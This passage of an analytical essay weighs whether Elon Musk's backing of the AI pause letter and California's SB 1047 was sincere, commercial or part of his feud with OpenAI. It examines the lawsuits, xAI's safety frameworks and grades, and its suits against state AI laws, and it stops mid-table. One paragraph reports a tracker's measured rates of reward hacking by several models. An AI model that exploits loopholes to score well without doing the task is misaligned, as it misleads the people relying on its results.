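The first two would have put more of the burden on xAI's larger rivals, and the third would have put more on xAI. None of this would have mattered much in an ordinary year, because serious liability required a catastrophe or an imminent threat of one.

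Routine compliance would have been hardest for xAI. Google and Meta had large legal departments that could handle a new law, while xAI was still building its organisation. Unlike xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks for their models by August 2024, so they had already done some of the work of writing a protocol. The audits and incident reports would also have taken up a larger share of xAI's smaller staff's time.

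SB 1047 was therefore a poor way to burden OpenAI, though a fairly good way to burden Meta. OpenAI's lawyers seem not to have thought of Musk's endorsement of the bill as an attack. They began the counterclaims with a list of the ways he had tried to harm the company, including press attacks, legal claims and a bid for its assets, but did not list the endorsement, although OpenAI had opposed the bill. They may have left it out because a company looks bad complaining that someone supported a safety bill.

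The strategic explanation works better if Musk was thinking about the companies behind xAI rather than those ahead of it. He had just opened one of the world's largest training clusters and could expect to be among the leaders soon. A leader may welcome rules that make it expensive for others to enter, and start-ups and investors worried that SB 1047 would do this. But the bill exempted companies until they spent more than $100 million on training a model. Anyone who could afford that could easily pay for an auditor and a compliance team, so the rules would have protected xAI from very few competitors.

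Musk could also have backed the bill because he expected Newsom to veto it, which would have earned him credit for supporting regulation without having to comply with it. If he thought there was an even chance of a veto, the expected cost of compliance was half of what it would otherwise have been. There is no known evidence of what he expected, and the veto was still a month away, but the possibility makes the endorsement somewhat weaker evidence that he sincerely supported regulation.

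### Whether building on was bad faith

Musk never slowed his own project. He kept hiring in 2023, and by the summer of 2024 xAI had built its Memphis cluster, in three months according to OpenAI's counterclaims. OpenAI also cited a report that he planned to expand the cluster tenfold. His accusers consider this the strongest sign that he wanted only other companies to stop.

But the letter called for a joint pause, and nobody else paused. Pichai called this a collective action problem, meaning that each developer might prefer that everyone stop but would lose by stopping alone. A sincere supporter of a pause can then keep building, which is roughly what Musk argued when he announced xAI. xAI also stayed below the letter's threshold during the six months in question, so it did nothing the letter had asked developers not to do.

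The size of the build-up is slightly stronger evidence of his motives than the fact that it continued. Someone who joined the race reluctantly might have settled for a modest laboratory that could influence the others, but Musk tried to get ahead of them. He could reply that a laboratory far behind the leaders has no influence. That argument is reasonable, but it would justify almost any amount of spending, which makes his behaviour nearly useless as evidence of what he believed.

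His silence about xAI is better evidence of bad faith. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, Musk's personal lawyer demanded access to confidential OpenAI documents a few weeks after the letter. Musk presented himself as a former donor and director worried about Microsoft's influence, and did not disclose that he was building a competitor. If that account is accurate, he was willing to hide his commercial interest in a private dealing where it plainly mattered. It would also suggest he was more interested in OpenAI than in his rivals generally.

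## The case that he was fighting OpenAI

Musk endorsed SB 1047 three weeks after suing OpenAI for the second time and five days after OpenAI came out against the bill. He may have cared more about hurting a company he had helped to found and could not control than about regulation or xAI's place among its rivals. Commercial strategy explains badly why he accepted a law that would bind xAI, but a grudge could explain it, because someone who is angry enough will accept harm to himself to see his opponent lose.

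### From the break to the first lawsuit

Musk fell out with OpenAI's other founders over control. In April 2016 he wrote that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The next year the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. OpenAI's counterclaims allege that Musk demanded most of the shares, a majority of the board and the job of chief executive. He had Jared Birchall, later xAI's first secretary, register a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Ilya Sutskever, one of the co-founders, told him that his plan risked an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is generally smarter than people.)

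The others also refused to let Tesla absorb OpenAI, and Musk left the board in February 2018. At the time he complained that OpenAI was too weak, not that it was dangerous. He told the others it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed billions of dollars a year. Five years later he signed the letter asking it to pause.

The quarrel took a long time to turn bitter. OpenAI calls Musk's departure "relatively amicable". In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which limited investors' returns and sent anything above the limit to the nonprofit. OpenAI says it offered Musk shares, which he declined, and that he did not object to the new structure. He later praised Copilot, a coding tool built on OpenAI's technology. This account comes from OpenAI, his opponent, but it relies heavily on his own messages.

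Musk argued at trial that he did not grasp until 2023 how far OpenAI had moved from its nonprofit roots, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. By then he was attacking the company on X. By his own account, he turned against OpenAI in the year he signed the pause letter, which supports the feud explanation. But OpenAI's for-profit arm was already four years old, while ChatGPT's success and xAI's founding were much more recent, so envy or competition may have mattered as much as OpenAI's structure.

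He first sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, in a California state court. He wanted the company to open-source its latest technology and stop licensing it to Microsoft. According to OpenAI, though, he had agreed with Sutskever in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He withdrew the suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk files new lawsuit against OpenAI over for-profit shift* (2024) reported that he gave no reason.

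### The federal suit, the bid and the verdict

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court. In *Complaint*, his lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), called the case "a textbook tale of altruism versus greed" and accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of exploiting Musk's fear of AI to get his money and his name. In November they added xAI as a plaintiff.

Musk and xAI also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have barred OpenAI, until the case was decided, from converting to a for-profit company and from discouraging investors from funding competitors such as xAI. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in March 2025. She held that Musk could not bring the complaint about investors because "Musk himself is not xAI", and noted that xAI had not denied raising over $11 billion. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable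 trust, which would have limited what OpenAI could do with the money, and offered an early trial.

On 10 February 2025, while Gonzalez Rogers was considering the request, Musk and a group of investors that included xAI offered $97.375 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer. OpenAI called it a sham intended to disrupt its restructuring, and alleged that one of the investors, Ron Baron, had suggested on television that the purpose was to see inside the company. Musk's lawyers insisted that the bid was serious, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files countersuit against Elon Musk's 'bad faith' attacks*. Gonzalez Rogers did not need to decide whether it was, but she observed that the bid undermined Musk's claim that transferring OpenAI's assets would do irreparable harm.

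If the offer was genuine, Musk was probably angry at the people running OpenAI, since he would hardly pay $97 billion for a company he wanted destroyed. If the bid was meant only to disrupt the restructuring, he may have been pursuing a feud or trying to slow a rival. Either way, the bid was not a form of restraint, because the buyers did not offer to train models more slowly or more carefully.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gave the cutoff dates as August 2021 and August 2022, because Musk had sued in August 2024.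 The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the finding when he told reporters it confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", since the jury made no such finding. OpenAI had argued that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business, but Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors did not reach that defence. Musk also overstated the outcome when he wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, since the court did not decide whether they had. He said he would appeal.

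The verdict bears on Musk's motives in one respect. If he had grounds to sue before August 2021, he waited until OpenAI had become the most successful company in the field and he had started a competitor. Some people hold a grudge for years, but the delay makes it less likely that OpenAI's structure was the only reason for his anger.

At trial, Musk sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. These remedies could have crippled OpenAI while leaving Google and Anthropic alone, and none would have required xAI to write a safety protocol. If Musk had only wanted to hurt OpenAI, the lawsuit he was already pursuing would have served him much better than SB 1047.

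### August 2024

| Date | Event | Distance from Musk's endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Musk sues OpenAI in federal court | 21 days before |
| 21 August | OpenAI writes to Senator Wiener opposing SB 1047 | 5 days before |
| 26 August | OpenAI backs a different California AI bill, AB 3211 | Earlier the same day |
| 26 August | Musk endorses SB 1047 | |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes SB 1047 | 2 days after |

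These dates make it plausible that OpenAI's letter provoked Musk. He was already accusing the company of abandoning its promise to develop AI safely, and its opposition to a safety bill gave him an opportunity to criticise it further. The order of events on 26 August comes from BTW Media, a small trade outlet. AB 3211 was about labelling AI-generated content, so it was not really a substitute for SB 1047, although the news report *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) called it an "alternative bill".

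Musk's endorsement could embarrass OpenAI even if the bill failed, because OpenAI's objections looked weaker once the owner of a competitor had accepted the same duties. Fortune (2024) put the two positions side by side, reporting OpenAI's opposition and then that Musk and Anthropic had given the bill some support.

However, the legislature's calendar would have put these events close together whatever Musk's motive was. Wiener had amended the bill that month and the session was about to end, so anyone who wanted to influence the final text had to speak up within a couple of weeks. Anthropic, which had no lawsuit against OpenAI, gave its qualified support in the same period.

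As an invented example, suppose Musk had a 60% chance of endorsing the bill in the week after OpenAI's letter if he was feuding, and a 40% chance if he was sincere. Someone who began by thinking the two motives equally likely should then raise the probability of the feud from 50% to 60%. The timing justifies a modest shift of that kind. An endorsement in June, before OpenAI opposed the bill, would have been much more informative, because it would have been strong evidence against the feud explanation.

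The wording of the post is evidence against a feud as the motive. Musk calls OpenAI "a lie" and "evil" when he attacks it, but his endorsement did not mention the company. He could have pointed out that OpenAI claimed to care about safety while fighting a safety law, which was close to the theme of his lawsuit. He also called the decision a tough call and acknowledged, perhaps with regret, that it would upset people. If he had wanted to upset OpenAI, that would have been a reason to endorse the bill. He did not mention the endorsement in court when Savitt asked about his posts on regulation, so he probably had not published it to help his case.

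### How a feud differs from a strategy

OpenAI has not distinguished between competitive strategy and a grudge as Musk's motive. When it filed its counterclaims in April 2025, it described his actions as "bad-faith tactics to slow down OpenAI" for his personal benefit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says Elon Musk is waging a personal war to take*. But the two motives would not always lead him to back the same rules. He would have a strategic reason to slow any rival if xAI gained more than it lost, whereas a grudge might lead him to back rules that hurt OpenAI even at a loss to xAI.

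Suppose a rule costs xAI an amount c, and costs its rivals a total of R, of which OpenAI pays O. If xAI gains g dollars in business for every dollar its rivals lose, a pure strategist supports the rule when

gR > c.

If Musk also values each dollar of harm to OpenAI at v dollars, for its own sake, he supports the rule when

gR + vO > c.

If the rule costs OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI $20 million each and g is 0.1, the strategist gains $8 million from his rivals' losses but loses $20 million himself, so he opposes it. Someone with a grudge supports it if v is more than 0.6. Such a grudge is possible but very strong, since he would give up more than 60 cents of his own money to cost OpenAI a dollar.

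The two motives come apart most clearly when a rule spares OpenAI or hits it alone.

| Rule | Strategist | Someone whose only aim is to hurt OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Burdens Google and Anthropic, but not OpenAI or xAI | Supports it | Does not care, or opposes it because it helps OpenAI |
| Burdens OpenAI and xAI equally, but not Google or Anthropic | Opposes it | Supports it if the grudge is strong enough |
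| Burdens all of them equally | Usually opposes it | Supports it if the grudge is strong enough |
| Burdens only OpenAI | Supports it | Supports it |

SB 1047 was closest to the third row. The feud explanation therefore accounts for Musk's support better than the strategic one does, but only if he was willing to hurt xAI to hurt OpenAI. The bill would also have affected Meta most, and it would probably have applied to xAI before OpenAI, so a grudge against OpenAI would have been a weaker reason to support it.

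Endorsing the bill would cost xAI much less than the law itself, though. If Musk's post raised the chance that the bill would become law by one percentage point, its expected cost to xAI was 1% of $20 million, or $200,000. Even a mild dislike of OpenAI could have justified that, given the embarrassment the post might cause. So the feud could explain the post even if SB 1047 was a poor weapon against OpenAI. But other motives could explain it too, because an act that costs so little is weak evidence of any motive.

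The pause letter was close to the last row at first, since OpenAI was the only company known to have reached the level of GPT-4. Someone trying to help xAI would have worried that a pause would let Google catch up with OpenAI before xAI could, but someone who mainly wanted OpenAI to lose its lead would not have cared who took it. The letter therefore fits a feud with OpenAI better than a strategy to help xAI, although it fits both.

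The clearest test of whether Musk was targeting OpenAI would be his support for a rule that burdened Google or Anthropic but spared OpenAI, and he is not known to have backed one. His old emails offer a partial test. In February 2016, when Google's DeepMind was ahead and OpenAI was his own project, he wrote to Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". By 2023 OpenAI was ahead and he had a new project. Musk seems to dislike any leading AI company he does not control, rather than OpenAI in particular. That dislike could come from ambition or from a real fear of concentrated power, but his 2017 demand for control of OpenAI makes ambition hard to dismiss.

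Musk's grudge against OpenAI and his fear of AI could also have been one motive. If he believed that Altman had deceived him about safety, he had reason to think OpenAI in particular would be reckless with powerful AI. He could then have supported SB 1047 out of both anger at OpenAI and a sincere wish to see it regulated, without necessarily knowing which mattered more.

### Evidence that does not fit a feud

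Musk was warning about AI and calling for oversight in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, so the feud cannot be the source of his views. At most, it explains why he acted on them in March 2023 and August 2024.

His treatment of xAI's own structure is more awkward. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. It gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk's first suit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its public mission for profit, was pending. Toberoff and Parkkinen still described xAI as "a Nevada benefit corporation" in the amended complaint that November. They may not have known about the change. OpenAI's lawyers apparently did not know either, because they had good reason to expose Musk as a hypocrite but still called xAI a public benefit corporation in their counterclaims the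 following April.

Musk could answer that only OpenAI owed anything to a charity, because it had taken charitable donations and xAI had not. The distinction is legally fair, but it does not explain why xAI gave up an existing public commitment. The change suggests that Musk put the business ahead of his quarrel with OpenAI. Someone intent on winning an argument about corporate structure would have kept a status that made xAI look better than OpenAI, particularly as OpenAI later turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The episode is better evidence about the lawsuits than about SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI whatever its legal form.

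In July 2026, two months after losing the trial, Musk proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give one another a week or two to review new models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported that Musk acknowledged this would mean cooperating with Altman. Musk said that if they had to talk, they would, and would "set aside our personal differences for the good of the world".

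Musk suggested letting OpenAI examine Grok before its release, which he would be unlikely to do if he were ruled by a grudge. But the arrangement would also have given him an early look at OpenAI's models, which a trailing developer might want for commercial reasons. He was also not very conciliatory that summer. He still called Altman "Scam Altman" online, and xAI was appealing the dismissal of a separate suit that accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. In June a federal judge had found that xAI still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

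In September, Musk and Altman both backed Amodei's call for pacing. If Musk chose his positions on restraint mainly to oppose OpenAI, one would expect him to have rejected the call or kept quiet. However, he wrote "Dario is right", which let him agree with Altman without naming him.

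## Did xAI accept rules that bound xAI?

If Musk backed the pause letter and SB 1047 because he feared AI, we would expect xAI to have accepted some safety rules that slowed it down or cost it money. If he mainly wanted to slow his rivals or hurt OpenAI, xAI had no reason to accept such rules unless they burdened its competitors more. xAI's response to rules that applied to it is therefore better evidence of his motives than his posts.

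A sincere supporter of restraint might still refuse to slow down alone, but that does not justify skipping easy steps, such as publishing test results, or opposing laws that bind every large developer.

### The safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. A safety framework is a developer's policy for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation now refers to these documents.

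 xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened.

The draft committed the company to very little. xAI (2025) expected it to apply only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not cover Grok-3, which xAI released a week later. The company promised an updated version within three months but took more than six.

| Date | Version | Deadline close to it |
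|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Draft Risk Management Framework | The Paris summit opens the same day |
| 20 August 2025 | Final Risk Management Framework | EU duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August |
| 30–31 December 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | SB 53 takes effect on 1 January |
| 30 June 2026 | Revised Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | EU regulators can enforce those duties from 2 August |

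xAI published each version of its framework close to a diplomatic or legal deadline, so the frameworks are better evidence that it meets its obligations, sometimes late, than that it restrains itself voluntarily. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI is still ahead of some developers in having a framework at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted it among twelve companies that had published one.

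In the August 2025 version, xAI (2025) covered malicious use and loss of control, and described thresholds that it "may utilize". The current version is more demanding. xAI (2026) commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and to evaluations before any public release. It will proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The assessments cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

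This comes fairly close to SB 1047's rule against releasing dangerous models, except that xAI decides what is acceptable and judges its own models. The sections on analysing and accepting risk mention thresholds and risk tiers but give no numbers for them. The emergency commitments are weaker still. xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would make harm materially more likely, and it "may" study afterwards what went wrong.

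The framework also describes loss of control in much less alarming terms than Musk does. He told jurors in spring 2026 that AI "could kill us all". About two months later, xAI described exact loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". A developer can honestly decline to predict how a disaster would unfold, and xAI does test its models for deception. But Musk once put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 20%, and as xAI's owner he could have insisted on firmer commitments.

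### Published safety tests

xAI began publishing safety tests late, then improved. There is no public record of a safety report accompanying Grok-3. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 but dated its model card 20 August, the same day as the final framework. With Grok 4.1 it was prompt. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a filing in one of xAI's lawsuits, lists a model card from 17 November 2025, the day the model came out.

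After the veto, xAI could still have run the tests that SB 1047 would have required and published the results. This would have taken some staff time and perhaps caused a short delay. xAI may have run such tests privately, but its failure to publish results counts against the sincerity of its concern, because it could have taken this small step whatever its rivals did.

A former engineer sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that it illegally fired him for raising safety concerns. He now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If his allegation is true, xAI did what SB 1047's whistleblower protections would have forbidden.

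Outside tests of newer models have given mixed results. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker of AI hazards that includes reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported a reward-hacking rate of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan had a link to xAI, since Hendrycks had advised both companies. A poor score may reflect weak engineering rather than indifference to safety.

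### Agreements with other developers and governments

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members share information about dangerous flaws, security threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI take part, but xAI does not. In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) listed the Forum's best practices among its references. The June 2026 version does not list them.

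Joining the Forum would have required little of xAI and given it some of the contact between laboratories that Musk proposed in July 2026. Musk's feud with OpenAI, one of the Forum's founders, might explain why xAI stayed out, though its absence is harder to explain if safety was his priority.

xAI's response to the European Union's code of practice is more favourable to him. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter. It objected that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

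By signing only that chapter, xAI accepted the part about catastrophic risk and rejected the rest, as one would expect from a company that disliked regulation in general but made an exception for extreme dangers. The chapter it signed is also the longest, with duties to assess risks, secure models and report serious incidents. However, the AI Act applies to xAI whether it signs or not, so signing mainly gave the company a recognised way to show compliance.

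On 29 September 2026 xAI signed the White House accord on "super intelligence", as did Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These would be real changes for xAI, but the accord is not legally binding. A company with no interest in safety would probably have signed too, because every large American rival was signing and refusing would have meant publicly snubbing the president. Appointing an auditor with the power to publish unwelcome findings would be much better evidence that xAI is interested in safety.

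### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also grades AI companies on safety. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

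xAI scored 0.65, an F, and came seventh of nine. Anthropic led with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. In the previous edition, in winter 2025, xAI had been fourth with a D.

The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research. They also criticised the company for having no audit or oversight body and no clear authority to decide when a model was too dangerous, which in their view made its thresholds effectively non-binding. They attributed xAI's F for current harms to Grok's mass production of sexualised images, including images of minors.

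The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it depends on public information and cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. xAI made this harder by not answering the survey, for the first time since the index began. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the reviewers did not see the fuller framework that xAI issued at the end of that month. That framework might have raised xAI's grade for safety frameworks from a D, but it would not have fixed the problems with Grok's images.

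The panel may also favour regulation more than most experts do. One member, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for it. But the panel graded xAI's competitors too, and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, scored twice as high as xAI. The grades are therefore fairly strong evidence that xAI did less about safety than the other large American developers.

### Silence on later safety laws

After SB 1047 failed, several states took up narrower bills on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to disclose safety information, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public stance by xAI on SB 53, the RAISE Act or federal preemption (a national rule that would override state AI laws). By June 2026 it had still found none, and xAI had taken no public stance on SB 315 either.

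| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Endorsed | No public stance | Trade group opposed | No public stance | No public stance |
| RAISE Act | None recorded | None recorded | Industry groups opposed | Opposed through industry groups | No public stance |
| SB 315 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | No public stance |
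| Federal preemption (2025) | Opposed | Supported | Called for federal leadership | Supported | No public stance |

The public record also shows no xAI position on SB 813, a California proposal to have independent bodies certify AI developers.

The closest thing to a company view is in SpaceX's filing for its share sale. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reported that SpaceX named the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as sources of regulatory risk for xAI. Companies have to warn investors about laws that might cost them money, so listing these laws as risks is not the same as opposing them.

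xAI's silence counts against sincere concern, but only moderately. SB 53 was a milder version of a bill that Musk had endorsed, and another post would have cost him nothing. On the other hand, xAI did not join the campaigns against these laws, as Google and Meta did through their trade groups.

The silence does not fit the other explanations very well either. If Musk endorsed SB 1047 to embarrass OpenAI, he had another chance in 2025, when OpenAI was urging California not to add its own requirements to federal and global ones. If he wanted to burden his rivals, he could have backed SB 53 too. His support for SB 1047 looks more like a single decision, perhaps made on Hendrycks's advice, than part of a lasting campaign.

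### The suit over training data

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. Newsom signed it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. Developers must disclose where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The law covers models released since the start of 2022.

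xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three constitutional claims:

- **Trade secrets.** xAI argues that details of its datasets are valuable property, and that forcing it to publish them takes that property without compensation.
- **Compelled speech.** xAI argues that the state is forcing it to speak. Courts usually let governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures from businesses, under a 1985 Supreme Court decision called *Zauderer*. xAI wants to confine that rule to preventing deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale.
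- **Vagueness.** xAI argues that the law does not make clear what a developer has to disclose.

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing the law during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI had the right to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but that its trade-secret claim was too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law*. As Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported, California's justice department celebrated the ruling as a "key win".

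xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. On 22 July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief for the state, comparing the law to an ingredient label. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief, filed the same day, on the public's need for more transparency. There is no public record of a decision on the appeal.

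AB 2013 would probably have required little of xAI. Sokhansanj (2026) noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their training data summaries instead of suing, and that OpenAI's was particularly general. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI could comply with a short web page.

xAI may have had more to hide than its rivals. MIT Technology Review reported that Musk admitted at the 2026 trial that xAI distils OpenAI's models, which means training its own models on their answers. A law that asks about synthetic data could make such practices more visible. There is no direct evidence that this was why xAI sued, but a commercial reason of some kind is easier to see than one related to safety.

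### The suit over discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205 covers AI systems that help make important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and education. It requires developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers must also disclose how they trained their systems and what risks of discrimination might arise.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, in a case called *X.AI v. Weiser* after Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. It objected that the law would make developers "embed the state’s preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reported. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, set out its four claims. xAI argues that the law violates free speech, regulates companies outside Colorado, is too vague,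 and denies people equal protection.

The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argues that the law makes developers liable for unequal results and so pushes them to discriminate, and it objects to the law's exemption for systems meant to increase diversity. This was the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) linked the department's move to a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws.

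xAI had taken no public stance on preemption, but it was now working with an administration that wanted to use the courts for much the same purpose. It had sued before the department joined, so it was not simply following the government's lead.

Three days later, a magistrate judge put the case on hold at both sides' request. Under the order from the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026), xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the law or for any replacement. Colorado cannot penalise xAI for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court decides that request. In May the legislature passed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, and Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reported that the governor was likely to sign it. The April order is the latest court action on the public record.

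Suing over this law is weak evidence against Musk's sincerity, because the law had critics across the political spectrum, and both Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had reservations about it.

### Catastrophe, disclosure and discrimination

Musk could argue that neither lawsuit contradicts his support for SB 1047, because someone can want strict laws against catastrophe and still think that states should not regulate anything else about AI. A summary of training data would not stop anyone from building a biological weapon, and a rule about biased hiring software would not keep a powerful AI under control.

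The best evidence for this defence is how xAI responded to AB 2013 and SB 53, which both took effect on 1 January 2026. In the last days of 2025, it sued over AB 2013 and, a day or two later, published a framework of the kind that SB 53 requires. It is not known to have challenged SB 53 in court. Its choice of chapters in the EU code fits the same pattern.

When Musk endorsed SB 1047, a bill on AI catastrophes, he was already fighting a California disclosure law. His social network, X, had sued the state in 2023 over a law that required platforms to report how they moderated content. The later lawsuits therefore do not show that he changed his mind.

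But this defence explains the lawsuits better than the rest of the record. xAI did not publicly support SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, though all three addressed catastrophic risk. Its compliance with SB 53 is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because the law required it. Musk may sincerely distinguish catastrophic risk from other subjects, but his company has mostly used that distinction to decide what to oppose.

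### Which arguments would have threatened SB 1047

The lawsuits could also affect AI rules they don't challenge, since courts would apply the same principles to those rules. Some of xAI's arguments would have endangered SB 1047, which Musk endorsed.

| Legal argument | Where xAI makes it | Likely effect on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | California and Colorado | Serious for the parts that required publication |
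| Regulating other states | Colorado | Serious for the whole bill as applied to xAI |
| Vagueness | California and Colorado | Possible, but probably limited |
| Trade secrets | California | Small |
| Equal protection | Colorado | None |

The safety protocols and audit reports that SB 1047 would have made public neither propose a sale nor correct a misleading advertisement. If courts had narrowed *Zauderer* as xAI asks, California would have needed a much stronger justification for requiring developers to publish them. Sokhansanj warned that the same reasoning would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question. The narrower reading would probably not have affected SB 1047's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, because that was not a disclosure rule.

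xAI's argument that Colorado may not regulate developers outside its borders could have damaged SB 1047 even more. If the argument is right, California would have had trouble applying the bill to xAI's training runs in Tennessee. But xAI may well lose on this point, because the Supreme Court weakened this kind of argument in 2023 when it rejected a challenge to a California law on pork from out-of-state farms.

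The other claims would have been weaker against SB 1047. It let developers remove trade secrets from what they published, which would have answered most of xAI's complaint about its datasets. A company could have challenged its "reasonable care" standard as vague, and Colorado's law uses the same phrase, but courts have long applied that standard in negligence cases. The equal protection claim would not have applied, because SB 1047 had nothing to do with race, sex or other protected characteristics.

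Lawyers often make every argument that might win, so Musk may never have considered how xAI's arguments would affect safety laws. Still, xAI could have protected its datasets with much less danger to SB 53 by limiting its California case to trade secrets and vagueness. Instead it asked the courts for a rule that could weaken safety disclosures across the industry, to avoid publishing the kind of summary that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted.

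## Did Musk's support follow xAI's place in the race?

If Musk backed restraint to help xAI catch up, he should have pressed for it hardest when the company was behind and lost interest when it came near the front. Fear of AI would more likely have led to steadier support, or support that grew as models became more capable. Year by year, his record looks strategic. He called for restraint in 2023 and 2024, made no known call in 2025, when xAI almost caught up with the leaders, and spoke up again in the summer of 2026, when it had fallen behind. The match is weaker month by month, and by 2026 Musk was also earning billions of dollars from his rivals' growth.

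### Where xAI stood

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table compares xAI's best model at each date with the best from any developer, using Epoch's data from 1 September 2026.

| Period | xAI's best score | Best score of any developer | Gap | Business interest | Musk's stance on restraint |
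|---|---|---|---|---|---|
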